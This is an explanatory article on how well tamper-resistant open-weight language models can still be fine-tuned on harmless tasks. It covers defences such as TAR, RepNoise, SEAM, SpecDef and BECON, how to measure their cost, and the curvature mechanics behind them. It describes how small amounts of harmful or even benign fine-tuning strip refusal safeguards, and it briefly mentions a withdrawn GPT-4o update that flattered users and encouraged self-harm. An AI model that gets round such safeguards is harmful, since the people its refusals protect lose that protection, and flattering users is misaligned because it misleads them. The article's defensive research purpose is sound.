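# Benign fine-tuning performance of tamper-resistant language models

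## Tamper-resistant models and the fine-tuning they should still allow

A tamper-resistant language model is one that its developer has altered before release so that harmful behaviour is hard to train back into it. Tamper resistance applies mainly to models that anyone can download, because the developer loses control over them at release. But the alteration may also make the model hard to train on harmless data. Benign fine-tuning performance measures this side effect by comparing how quickly, stably and accurately the altered model learns tasks its developer permits with how an unaltered model learns them.

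### Open weights and the demand for fine-tuning

The weights, or parameters, of a language model are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine the text it produces. If a developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download it, run it and train it further. Users of a closed model can only send text to the developer's servers and get text back. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months.

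Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open release broadens research and makes power less concentrated. Their example is DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose release let independent researchers run safety studies on a system near the frontier. But open release also removes the usual safety tools. A company that serves a closed model can filter its inputs and outputs, and it can withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o and restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not withdraw its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

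Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, on a smaller dataset, for a particular purpose. Much of what people download from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, is a modified version of another model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that models made by supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired output) account for 21% of downloads, more than for any other method of deriving one model from another.

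Most reasons for fine-tuning are mundane. In the online discussions covered by *When Models Meet Users* (2026), users want a model to handle a new language or read handwriting, and they ask mostly about smaller models, which need less hardware. Fine-tuning can also help a model write code for a specialised domain. In *Exploring different approaches to customize language models for domain-specific text-to-code generation* (2026), it improved accuracy more than prompting-based methods did. Not all developers need fine-tuning, though. Of the 20 deployed AI agents in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 14 ran on off-the-shelf models, and the teams relied mainly on careful prompts for frontier models. If tamper resistance made fine-tuning harder, it would probably affect mainly developers with smaller models and narrower tasks, who are also unlikely to have much computing power to spare for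 longer training.

### How fine-tuning works

Language models produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A fine-tuning dataset is a set of prompts, each with the response the developer wants, and the loss measures how improbable those responses are under the current weights:

L(θ) = − Σ log p(response | prompt; θ)

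Here θ stands for all the weights, and the sum runs over the examples. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6.

Training lowers the loss in small moves. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry records how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. One training step computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and moves the weights the opposite way:

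θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. An epoch is one pass through the dataset, so 4,000 examples in batches of 8 take 500 steps per epoch.

The largest usable learning rate depends on curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends as the weights change. For a loss with a single weight, L = ½σθ², the curvature is σ and the minimum is at zero. Each gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies θ by (1 − ησ). With σ = 10 and η = 0.05, the distance to the minimum halves at every step. With η = 0.25, θ switches sides of the minimum at every step and the distance grows by half, so training diverges. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for smooth, bowl-shaped losses: a step lowers the loss as long as η stays below 2/σₘₐₓ, where σₘₐₓ is the largest curvature in any direction. The loss of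 a real language model is not bowl-shaped, so this limit is only a guide, and developers find workable rates by trial.

Few people use this bare update in practice. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The most common optimizers, Adam and its variant AdamW, keep running averages of past gradients and scale the change separately for each weight. The learning rate still sets the overall size of the changes.

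Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory and leaves the developer with a complete new copy of the model for each task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way. Their method freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains a small addition to it, the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8 (the width of the thin matrices), B and A together hold about 65,500, or 256 times fewer. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model, and afterwards the developer can add BA into W₀ and run the model at its normal speed. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. LoRA multiplies BA by a scaling constant, and under Adam, changing that constant has roughly the same effect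 as changing the learning rate. Published LoRA learning rates are therefore hard to interpret without the scaling constant.

### Why ordinary safety training is easily lost

Before release, developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, typically by having them imitate example refusals and then rewarding the responses people prefer. This training gives substantial protection while the weights stay fixed, but much less once someone trains the model further. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on a few adversarially designed examples largely removed the safeguards of Llama 2, an open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed one. Fine-tuning on popular instruction datasets with no harmful intent also weakened the safeguards, though less.

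Researchers still disagree about why a small amount of harmful fine-tuning can undo safety training. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the prompts in their harmful-request benchmark. After those words, its token probabilities on harmful text were much closer to those of the model before safety training. Harmful fine-tuning changes the probabilities of those early tokens the most, which would explain why so little is enough.

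Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, locate the weakness in the last layers of the network. They argue that safety training leaves harmful knowledge in place and adds a route from that knowledge to a refusal. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, models that had refused almost all harmful requests complied with up to 85.7% of them, while accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%. A few safety examples restored the refusals, which suggests that fine-tuning had not erased what the refusals depend on.

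An older explanation blames a few unusual training examples whose gradients conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning on harmless examples with high conflict, with low conflict and chosen at random, and refusal broke down to a similar degree each time. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a different explanation of why fine-tuning even on maths problems can damage safety, which is that the first updates barely touch the directions in weight space on which safety depends, but training then bends into them. This account and the routing account could both be true. The routing account has the clearer lesson for defenders. If the harmful ability survives underneath, more refusal training of the same kind won't help much, so a defence has to act on the ability itself or on the training process.

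### What a tamper-resistant safeguard tries to add

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, describe a contest between a defender, who releases model weights with a safeguard, and an adversary, who can change those weights in any way within a limited computing budget, such as 500 steps of fine-tuning. The safeguard counts as tamper-resistant if the model still scores well on a safety test after a broad range of strong tampering attempts. Depending on the safeguard, the test checks whether the model refuses harmful requests or whether it lacks hazardous knowledge, for instance about biological weapons. The paper excludes adversaries who could spend a large fraction of the original training cost, since they could train a model of their own.

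Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome. They report that, in tests by outside teams, the best defences have withstood only several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

Tamirisa and colleagues point out that a safeguard could strongly resist tampering by overwriting the weights with noise, but the model would be useless. A defence that kept the model's present abilities but blocked all further training would be a milder case of the same failure. The model would still answer questions, but nobody could adapt it, and adaptation is a large part of why people want open weights. Nguyen and colleagues' definition of model immunization, a common name for this kind of defence, therefore requires the released model to be harder to fine-tune towards harm but still able to adapt to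 benign tasks.

### What the main kinds of defence change

Tamirisa and colleagues' method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), starts with a model that has an ordinary safeguard and trains it against simulated tampering. In each round, the algorithm runs several steps of harmful fine-tuning, checks how much of the safeguard survived, and adjusts the starting weights so that more would survive next time. A second loss term keeps the model's predictions and internal activations on ordinary text close to what they were.

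RepNoise changes a model's representations, the patterns of activity that a text produces in the network's layers. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) build on evidence that safety training suppresses harmful representations but leaves them recoverable. Their training loss has one term that pushes the representations of harmful text towards random noise, another that raises the model's loss on harmful responses, and a third that protects general ability by keeping the loss on harmless text low.

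*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) presents SEAM, a method that builds on the idea of a self-destructing model, which Henderson and colleagues introduced in 2023. SEAM computes one gradient on harmful data and one on harmless data, and trains the model so that the two point in opposite directions. A step that improves the model on harmful data then makes it worse at ordinary tasks, so an attacker who persists ends up with a broken model.

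SpecDef, described in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), changes how a model trains without changing its outputs. It picks a few weight matrices and multiplies their largest singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its input along its main directions) by a constant, then inserts an extra layer that cancels the change. This makes the loss curve much more sharply, which forces small learning rates. The method does not distinguish between harmful and harmless data.

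BECON, from Nguyen and colleagues, also reshapes the loss surface, but targets the loss on harmful data. It flattens that loss around the released weights, so a small step barely reduces it. It also raises the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. A high ratio tends to slow training because the steepest direction limits the learning rate, while the shallowest needs a high rate to make progress. Nguyen and colleagues argue that raising the ratio is not enough without the flattening, since the loss can still fall quickly wherever harmful gradients stay large.

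*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) intervenes earliest, by filtering the training data. The team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text on dual-use biology, meaning biology that could help with weapons as well as with legitimate research. A keyword list flagged suspect documents, and in the fuller version of the pipeline a small classifier reviewed them. Fine-tuning then has little hidden knowledge to uncover and must teach the subject almost from the beginning. Unlike methods that alter a finished model, filtering adds no deliberate obstacle to learning. However, a user can still supply the missing facts in a prompt.

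A developer who downloads a tamper-resistant model for a harmless task, such as sorting customer complaints in Finnish, doesn't see how the defense works. She has a dataset, a limited computing budget and a training recipe that worked on the undefended version. She needs to know whether the same recipe will train the defended model as quickly and smoothly, and whether the result will be as good.

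## What to measure, on which tasks, and against which baseline

Testing whether a defended model trains as well as an ordinary one requires a definition of "as well". The usual starting point is *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), by Domenic Rosati's group, which later built RepNoise. The paper sets out four conditions for a successful defence and calls a model that meets them immunized.

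### The four immunization conditions

To test a model's resistance to harmful fine-tuning, the defender picks a measure of harmfulness, such as a toxicity classifier's score, and a threshold φ for the highest acceptable value. Resistance is strong if the model's harmfulness never exceeds φ, however long an attacker trains it. Resistance is weak if harmfulness eventually exceeds φ, but only after more training steps than the attacker can run.

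Stability means that the defended model, before any fine-tuning, does about as well as the original on harmless tasks. Generalization means that the defence also works against harmful data the defender never had, ideally including data from another domain. For example, a defence built with toxic text would also hold against harmful question answering.

Benign fine-tuning tests check the fourth condition, trainability:

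min g(M*[t₁], D_ok) ≈ min g(M[t₂], D_ok), with |t₁ − t₂| ≤ ε

M is the original model, M* is the defended one, and the number in square brackets counts the steps of fine-tuning on a harmless dataset, D_ok. The function g measures performance. Because the formula takes a minimum, g must fall as the model improves, as loss does. If g is accuracy, the minimum becomes a maximum. The defended model should reach a best result close to the original's in a similar number of steps.

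The step tolerance, ε, makes this a condition on speed as well as quality. Without it, a defended model would pass even if it needed a hundred times as much training to reach the same accuracy. The paper gives no value for ε, and the effect of a fixed tolerance depends on how many steps the original model needs. A tolerance of 100 steps lets the defended model train 2% longer than an original that needs 5,000 steps, but three times as long as one that needs 50. Read literally, the formula also fails a defended model that learns much faster than the original, which is presumably unintended. The ≈ sign implies a second tolerance, for the score. A tester should fix both tolerances before the first run, because it is easy to choose a generous value after seeing the results.

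The paper calls trainability optional, because a model that nobody can fine-tune is still protected against harmful fine-tuning. On that view, a method like SpecDef, which hampers training on all data, could be a good defence. Many users would not notice, since they only prompt the model.

But according to the same passage, a lack of trainability would create strong social pressure to undo defences for harmless reasons. A hospital would have a motive to remove a defence that stopped it from training a model to summarise its notes, and far more people are in the hospital's position than in an attacker's. If one of them published a copy without the defence, attackers could download it. A defence that frustrates honest users could therefore become less effective over time.

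Later papers tend to require trainability. Rosati and colleagues repeat the four conditions in the RepNoise paper but drop the word "optional", arguing that defenders release weights so that people can train them on harmless tasks. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) described the field as still lacking a precise definition of an immunized model and proposed a framework for linear models. Its stated aims include keeping the model useful on non-harmful tasks. Treating trainability as optional makes most sense for a model that people will only run as it is.

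### Measuring the damage

The trainability formula gives a pass or a fail, but a developer also needs to know how large the damage is. Let B(t) be the baseline's score after t steps and D(t) the defended model's score, with higher scores better. Let T be the length of the run, and let t_B(s) and t_D(s) be the steps at which each model first reaches a target score s. Then:

Gap in final score = B(T) − D(T)

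Gain retained = [D(T) − D(0)] / [B(T) − B(0)]

Steps-to-target ratio = t_D(s) / t_B(s)

An undamaged model would have a gap of 0, a gain retained of 1 and a ratio of 1. The three measures can give very different estimates of the damage, as the following invented scores show.

| Training steps | Baseline | Defended model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 |
| 200 | 70 | 45 |
| 800 | 79 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 78 |

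After 1,000 steps the gap in final score is 2 points, which looks like slight damage. The gain retained is 48/40, or 1.2, as if the defence had helped the model learn. For a target score of 70, the steps-to-target ratio is 800/200, so the defended model takes four times as many steps.

The gain retained of 1.2 is misleading because it includes recovered performance as well as new learning. This defence lowered the starting score by ten points, and fine-tuning restored most of them. The final gap is also misleading because it depends on when training stops. A developer who could run only 200 steps would end up 25 points behind, with a gain retained of 0.5.

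The ratio depends on the target score. For a target of 79, the baseline needs 800 steps and the defended model has not reached it when the run ends, so we know only that the ratio exceeds 1.25. A sensible target lies above both starting scores and below the baseline's final score, and a report should state how many runs never reached it. It also helps to evaluate often, because if a tester scores the models only every ten steps, a ratio of 2 between runs of 10 and 20 steps may be mostly rounding error.

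The SpecDef paper, by Rosati and colleagues, measures steps to target by counting the steps until a model passes 60% on a test of hazardous knowledge or until training diverges. Because either event ends the count, a low count does not always mean the model reached the target. At one learning rate, ordinary Llama-3.1-8B and a model with SpecDef both show 10 steps, but the first had reached 61%, while the second had diverged and scored about 20%. The paper marks diverged runs and prints the final score beside each count, and a benign test should report at least the same information.

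Their models also start from different scores, with ordinary Llama-3.1-8B at 48% and a version after unlearning (training meant to remove particular knowledge) at 20%. The paper acknowledges that unequal starts could confound a comparison of speed, but notes that models with the earlier defences all reached the target eventually. This addresses whether those defences hold, but not how much they slow training. Step counts can also vary a lot between repeated runs. In one setting, three runs averaged 176 steps with a spread of ±288, so a ratio from a single pair of runs is weak evidence.

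### Headroom, ceilings and floors

These measures are uninformative if the model has nothing left to learn from a task. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* therefore advises choosing tasks that models do badly on before training and much better on afterwards. It recommends GEM, a collection of text-generation benchmarks, especially the tasks that involve structured data.

The RepNoise paper follows this advice with five GEM tasks, scored with ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words an answer shares with a reference answer. One epoch of fine-tuning raised undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0.19 to 0.83 on ViGGO and from 0.20 to 0.74 on E2E NLG. These gains are so large that it would be obvious if a defence blocked half of the learning.

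The same defence could go unnoticed on a task where scores are already near the ceiling. If the baseline improves from 93% to 95%, a defended model that starts at 93% and learns nothing ends only two points behind. Gain retained also becomes erratic, because it divides by the baseline's two-point gain, so a one-point change in the defended model's score changes the result by 0.5.

Variation of that size is normal. The test set of GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems, has 1,319 questions, so a score around 87% has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. Label mistakes add further uncertainty. *KAIO* (2025), which deals with Korean benchmarks, argues that above roughly 80% accuracy, a difference such as 85% versus 90% probably reflects flaws in the dataset more than real differences in ability.

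In Nguyen and colleagues' results, some popular tasks barely distinguish between models and defences. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2-7B after ordinary safety training and with each of four defences, fifteen combinations in all. A fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, to imitate an attack. Accuracy ranged from 91.7% to 94.8% on SST2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, and from 82.4% to 86.8% on AG News, which sorts news articles into four topics. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, it ranged from 9.2% to 68.6%. SST2 alone is therefore not enough to conclude that a defence does no harm to fine-tuning performance.

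A task that is too hard or a run that is too short can also hide damage, because neither the defended nor the undefended model learns and the gap between them is close to zero. The weakest GEM task in the RepNoise paper, on weather conversations, comes near this, as the undefended model improved only from 0.06 to 0.25. GSM8K had a similar problem for Llama-2-7B, which scored about 18% after fine-tuning even without a defence.

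A low starting score doesn't always make a task a good test of learning, because the model may lack only the right format or prompt. *ZeroTuning* (2025) raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on SST2 by 18.4 points by adjusting how the model handles one initial token, without training any weights. In *GTA* (2025), Qwen3-4B's accuracy at classifying BBC News articles rose from 80.4% to 90.0% when it reasoned before answering. A few training steps might produce the same gains, so a defended model could achieve them and still be poor at learning harder tasks. Testers should therefore use a careful prompt when measuring the starting score. They can also fine-tune the baseline first and drop any task on which it barely improves.

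### The usual tasks on recent models

Nguyen and colleagues use SST2, AG News and GSM8K as their benign tasks, and the same tasks recur in related work. How much fine-tuning can still improve scores on them depends more on the model than on its release date.

Small models have plenty of room to improve on SST2. *AIM-ZO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-0.6B-Base scored 58% before fine-tuning, not far above chance, and between 83% and 89% after fine-tuning with five different methods. Larger models from the same family have much less room. In *BTZSC*, Aarab (2026) tested 38 models on 22 classification datasets without any task-specific training and scored them with F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. Across six sentiment datasets, two of them film reviews, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.88 and Qwen3-8B 0.90. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which is similar in size to Qwen3-4B, averaged 0.46. SST2 was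 not among the datasets, but its labels are of the same kind, so Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters or more probably have little room to improve on it.

It is harder to judge how much room for improvement AG News leaves. Aarab includes it in a topic average that also covers a dataset with 56 categories, so Qwen3-8B's 0.65 on that average is weak evidence of how well it handles AG News's four categories. The BBC News scores in *GTA* are a closer guide, and they suggest perhaps ten points of room for a model that reasons first. Nguyen and colleagues' models never got above 89% on AG News after fine-tuning, so the practical ceiling may also be low.

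Three papers report GSM8K scores before and after further training. *Rethinking Local Learning* (2026) fine-tuned three models on GSM8K using reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. *Staged Continual Adaptation of Multimodal Foundation Models for Japanese Financial Documents* (2026) followed a Japanese model through several rounds of training, including one on 150,000 maths problems. *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on OpenThoughts, a general reasoning dataset.

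| Model | GSM8K before (%) | GSM8K after (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| llm-jp-4-8B-Instruct | 58.5 | 73.8 | *Staged Continual Adaptation of Multimodal Foundation Models for Japanese Financial Documents* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.7 | 82.0 | *Rethinking Local Learning* |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.5 | 88.7 | *Rethinking Local Learning* |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.1 | 88.4 | *Rethinking Local Learning* |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.0 | 95.2 | *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* |

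GSM8K is still a useful test for the first two models, but the Qwen models have little room left to improve on it, and fine-tuning can even lower their scores. When *Rethinking Local Learning* trained Qwen3-4B on worked maths solutions, the model's GSM8K score fell from 85.1% to 81.2%. Gain retained is meaningless in such cases because its denominator is negative. Published starting scores are a poor substitute for measuring one's own, since prompts and scoring methods differ between papers. For example, Meta's technical report gives its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model 84.5% on GSM8K, far above the 69.7% in the table.

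Tasks with many categories seem to be better choices because models are less likely to do well on them without training. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on working out what a user wants from a short message. On SNIPS, which has only seven possible intents, 32 of the 41 passed 80% without training, including models that did very badly elsewhere. No model passed 80% on Banking77, which sorts bank customers' questions into 77 types, or on MASSIVE, MTOP and three other datasets. Finer distinctions also help within a familiar task. On SST-5, which grades sentiment in five steps instead of two, Qwen3-4B scored only 46% to 51% in *GTA*.

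A low score before fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning will raise it, since the labels may be noisy. Still, these datasets look promising and resemble work that companies want done.

### Permitted tasks near the forbidden domain

To be useful, a defence has to generalize beyond the exact examples its maker collected, but this can reduce trainability because the defence may also block permitted fine-tuning. For example, a defence against teaching a model about biological weapons might leave it able to learn to write restaurant descriptions but unable to learn ordinary microbiology.

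A benign test made up only of tasks far from the harmful domain can't detect damage to permitted tasks closer to it. Rosati and colleagues found that RepNoise still worked on five categories of harm withheld while they built the defence, but that it could fail on harmful questions from a different dataset. Its reach therefore seems fairly narrow, which is bad for resistance and probably good for permitted tasks. However, their GEM tasks are very different from harmful question answering, so they don't test the permitted tasks in between.

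For defences against abusive or violent text, content moderation is a natural choice of closely related benign task. A forum that trains a model to flag threats has to include threats in the training prompts, but the responses are only labels. Aarab's benchmark has several datasets of this kind, built from toxic Wikipedia comments. For defences that target hazardous biology, the related task could be answering university-level biology questions.

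A general ability score can't replace results on specific tasks. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) include a biology benchmark in *TamperBench*, a toolkit for testing tamper resistance, but their experiments rely on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They justify this by showing that when tampering lowers MMLU-Pro scores by 10% or more, scores on four other benchmarks usually drop by as much, but the biology benchmark is not one of the four. Results for near and remote tasks should also stay separate, because an average over several easy remote tasks could hide a serious failure on the near one.

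The remote tasks should resemble what people train open models to do, but there is little evidence about that. Download statistics show which methods people used, but not much about why. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists instruction following, alignment with human preferences and reasoning as the common kinds of ready-made fine-tuned model. These are published models, and a company that trains a model on its own invoices has little reason to publish it. In the online discussions mentioned earlier, users asked for new languages and handwriting recognition.

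The Japanese financial-documents project suggests that real adaptation can also come in stages. Its model's GSM8K score rose from 58.5% to 64.3% and then 73.8%, but fell to 71.6% after the last round. A single short run on one dataset wouldn't show whether a defended model performs well when fine-tuned in several stages.

Published tests fall well short of this. Hossain and colleagues compared the benign evaluations behind four defences and found no common test. Only one used SST2, which involves fine-tuning. Two others used general benchmarks that score the model without further fine-tuning, so they test its stability but not its trainability.

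### Choosing the baseline

A defended model often differs from the original in several ways. Its maker may have added refusal training or unlearning before the tamper-resistance step or along with it. A tester can compare the defended model with the original or with a version that went through only some of these changes, and this choice can reverse the conclusion about whether the defense hurts benign fine-tuning performance.

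Comparing the defended model with the original shows what someone loses by downloading the defended version instead. The comparison includes every loss, whatever its cause, so a researcher cannot use it to identify which change was responsible. Rosati and colleagues use this baseline in RepNoise's trainability test, where the original is the ordinary chat model.

Comparing against a model with the same safety training but no tamper resistance isolates the effect of the defence. In Nguyen and colleagues' GSM8K results for Llama-2-7B, the model with their defence, BECON, scored 15.97% after fine-tuning. The non-immunized model scored 18.17%, so BECON seems to lower the score by 2.2 points. But a model with only ordinary safety training scored 12.23%, so against that baseline BECON appears to raise the score by 3.7 points. Both comparisons are correct, because ordinary safety training lowered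 the score by 5.9 points and the model with BECON lost only 2.2.

Final-score gaps add up in this way, so a tester with all three models can split the total cost:

(original − defended) = (original − safety-trained) + (safety-trained − defended)

Steps-to-target ratios multiply instead. If safety training alone doubles the steps needed to reach a target and the defence then increases that number by 50%, the defended model needs three times as many steps as the original.

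If the defence protects an earlier round of unlearning, the matching baseline is the model with unlearning and no tamper resistance. Rosati and colleagues used this baseline for SpecDef. They started from a model unlearned with a method called ELM and compared versions with a SpecDef multiplier of 1,000 or more against one with a multiplier of 1, which leaves the weights unchanged. Because SpecDef barely changes the model's outputs, the versions start from practically the same score, which avoids the problem of unequal starts. This baseline matters most for permitted tasks near the forbidden domain. A model may learn ordinary biology slowly because unlearning removed knowledge the task relies on, with no added delay from tamper resistance.

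A model trained on filtered data, as in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance*, has no earlier undefended version to compare against, because the defence was there from the start of training. Its baseline has to be a matching model that the developer trained from scratch on the unfiltered data, since probably only the developer can afford to train one.

The baseline's score before fine-tuning belongs in the report, whichever baseline is used. Hossain and colleagues measured about 0.45 on MMLU-Pro for undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct and about 0.18 for the version with TAR. About 0.08 of that drop came from the TAR model not giving answers in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers. A model that starts this low can show a large gain from fine-tuning just by recovering lost performance, as in the invented example, so the final gap between it and the original model is the safer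 measure in such cases.

The defence's settings matter too. When Hossain and colleagues tuned the settings of a defence called Booster on the same Llama model, the drop it caused in MMLU-Pro score shrank from 0.14 to 0.08. A benign fine-tuning result therefore applies to one set of weights, and another model with the same defence might do better or worse.

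## Why a defence can slow or destabilise ordinary fine-tuning

A defended model can answer every question exactly as its baseline does and still respond very differently to training. Its answers depend only on the function its weights compute, but training also depends on how steeply the loss slopes and how sharply it bends in each direction around those weights. Several defences deliberately change this shape, and some of the change can carry over to permitted tasks.

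### Learning rates, curvature and the condition number

With a single weight, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by (1 − ησ), so one curvature σ decides which learning rates work. A loss with many weights bends by different amounts in different directions, but plain gradient descent has only one learning rate for all of them. Two weights are enough to show the problem:

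L(a, b) = ½(10a² + b²)

The minimum is at a = b = 0, and the curvature is 10 along a and 1 along b. Each step multiplies a by (1 − 10η) and b by (1 − η). The steep direction limits the learning rate, because if η exceeds 0.2 (2 divided by 10), a moves further from zero at every step. Progress along the flat direction then determines how long training takes. At η = 0.1, a reaches zero in one step, while b moves only a tenth of the way.

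The condition number κ is the largest curvature divided by the smallest, σₘₐₓ/σₘᵢₙ, which is 10 here. With η = 1/σₘₐₓ, the distance left in the flattest direction shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/κ per step. Cutting it a hundredfold therefore takes ln(100) / −ln(1 − 1/κ) steps:

| Largest curvature | Smallest curvature | Condition number | Learning rate | Steps to cut the error a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
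| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 44 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 459 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 4,603 |

A learning rate just below the stability limit roughly halves these step counts, but a condition number of 1,000 still requires about a hundred times as many steps as a condition number of 10.

Suppose a developer uses a learning rate of 0.1 that worked on the undefended model, but a defence has raised the curvature along a from 10 to 1,000. Each step now multiplies a by −99, so training diverges almost immediately. Lowering the rate to 0.001 makes training stable again but about a hundred times slower. The same increase in curvature can therefore cause either divergence or slow learning, depending on the learning rate.

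A defence can also reach a condition number of 1,000 by lowering the curvature along b from 1 to 0.01. The fine-tuner's old learning rate of 0.1 still works, but the loss drops quickly at first and then slowly as b approaches zero.

Zheng and colleagues start from the standard convergence result for bowl-shaped losses, in which w* stands for the best weights:

‖wₜ − w*‖² ≤ (1 − σₘᵢₙ/σₘₐₓ)ᵗ ‖w₀ − w*‖²

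This is an upper limit on the error, so it guarantees a minimum of progress but doesn't mean that training is slow. In the first example, the squared distance to the minimum falls a hundredfold in 22 steps, while the formula allows for 44.

Rosati and colleagues use two similar results in the SpecDef paper. If L is the largest curvature anywhere and d is the distance to a solution, plain gradient descent needs at most about (Ld/ε)² steps to bring the gradient's size below ε. For bowl-shaped losses, the fastest possible method of this type needs at most about √(2Ld²/ε) steps to bring the loss within ε of its minimum. Raising the curvature a thousandfold multiplies the first bound by a million and the second by about 32. Both are upper bounds, so they too don't show how slow a particular run will be.

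### How SpecDef raises curvature without changing outputs

Based on the same formulas, a defender could increase d, the distance to a good solution, but pretrained weights already lie close to good weights for most tasks. A defender could also try to trap training in a poor local minimum, but such minima are rare in deep networks and hard to find. Rosati and colleagues therefore chose to change the curvature.

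Curvature can rise while the output stays the same, as in a model with only two weights, w and c. For an input of 1, the output is cw and the target is 3, so the loss is ½(cw − 3)². The model starts with w = 2 and c = 1. The defender multiplies w by 1,000 and divides c by 1,000.

| | Original | After inflation |
|---|---|---|
| w | 2 | 2,000 |
| c | 1 | 0.001 |
| Output | 2 | 2 |
| Largest curvature | 4.3 | about 4,000,000 |
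| Highest stable learning rate | 0.46 | 0.0000005 |
| Output after one step at a rate of 0.1 | 2.52 | about 400,000 |

The original moves from 2 towards 3. In the inflated version, w magnifies any change in c two thousand times, so the first step sends the output far past the target. The harm doesn't depend on what the target means, because the same large w affects every nonzero input.

SpecDef does this to whole matrices. Every weight matrix θ can be written as θ = UΣVᵀ, in which Σ holds the singular values, and V and U the matching input and output directions. Multiplying the largest singular values by a constant α turns Σ into Σ̃, and the inserted layer shrinks the same directions again:

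UΣΣ̃⁻¹Uᵀ × UΣ̃Vᵀ = UΣVᵀ = θ

The left-hand matrix is the inserted layer and the middle one is the altered original. Their product is the old matrix, so the outputs differ only by rounding error. In the main experiments, Rosati and colleagues inflate the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. The alteration is a single calculation before release, and it takes less than 15 seconds for ten layers of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters.

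They also prove that the largest curvature of the loss is at least the largest singular value of the altered matrix, multiplied by factors for the surrounding layers and for how well their directions line up with it. When the directions line up badly, those factors are small and the guarantee is weak, so the paper advises inflating more layers or more singular values. In tests on small networks, both the curvature and the number of training steps rose with the singular value. Even there, the theoretical learning rate of 1/σₘₐₓ was too high, and the researchers had to use a tenth of it.

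The multiplier can be large enough to leave no usable learning rate. Many language models stop learning at rates below about 10⁻⁶ because the updates become too small to have any effect. Inflation lowers the highest stable rate, and if that rate falls below this minimum, training either diverges or makes no progress at every rate. Rosati and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a multiplier of about a million, the reciprocal of the lowest rate that works, although much smaller multipliers often sufficed in their tests.

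### Unchanged scores and broken training

Benchmarks give almost no sign of the alteration. The table lists how far accuracy moved at three multipliers, in percentage points.

| Multiplier | MMLU (general knowledge) | Winogrande (common sense) | ARC (school science) | HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +0.1 | 0.0 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| 100,000 | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
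| 1 billion | +0.1 | −1.0 | +1.0 | 0.0 |

Rosati and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, after an unlearning step, on questions about hazardous biology at five learning rates between 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁵. Without SpecDef, the model reached their target score at every rate, in 26 to 120 steps on average. With SpecDef at a multiplier of one million, every run had diverged by step 10. The team checked the model only every ten steps, so the runs may have diverged sooner.

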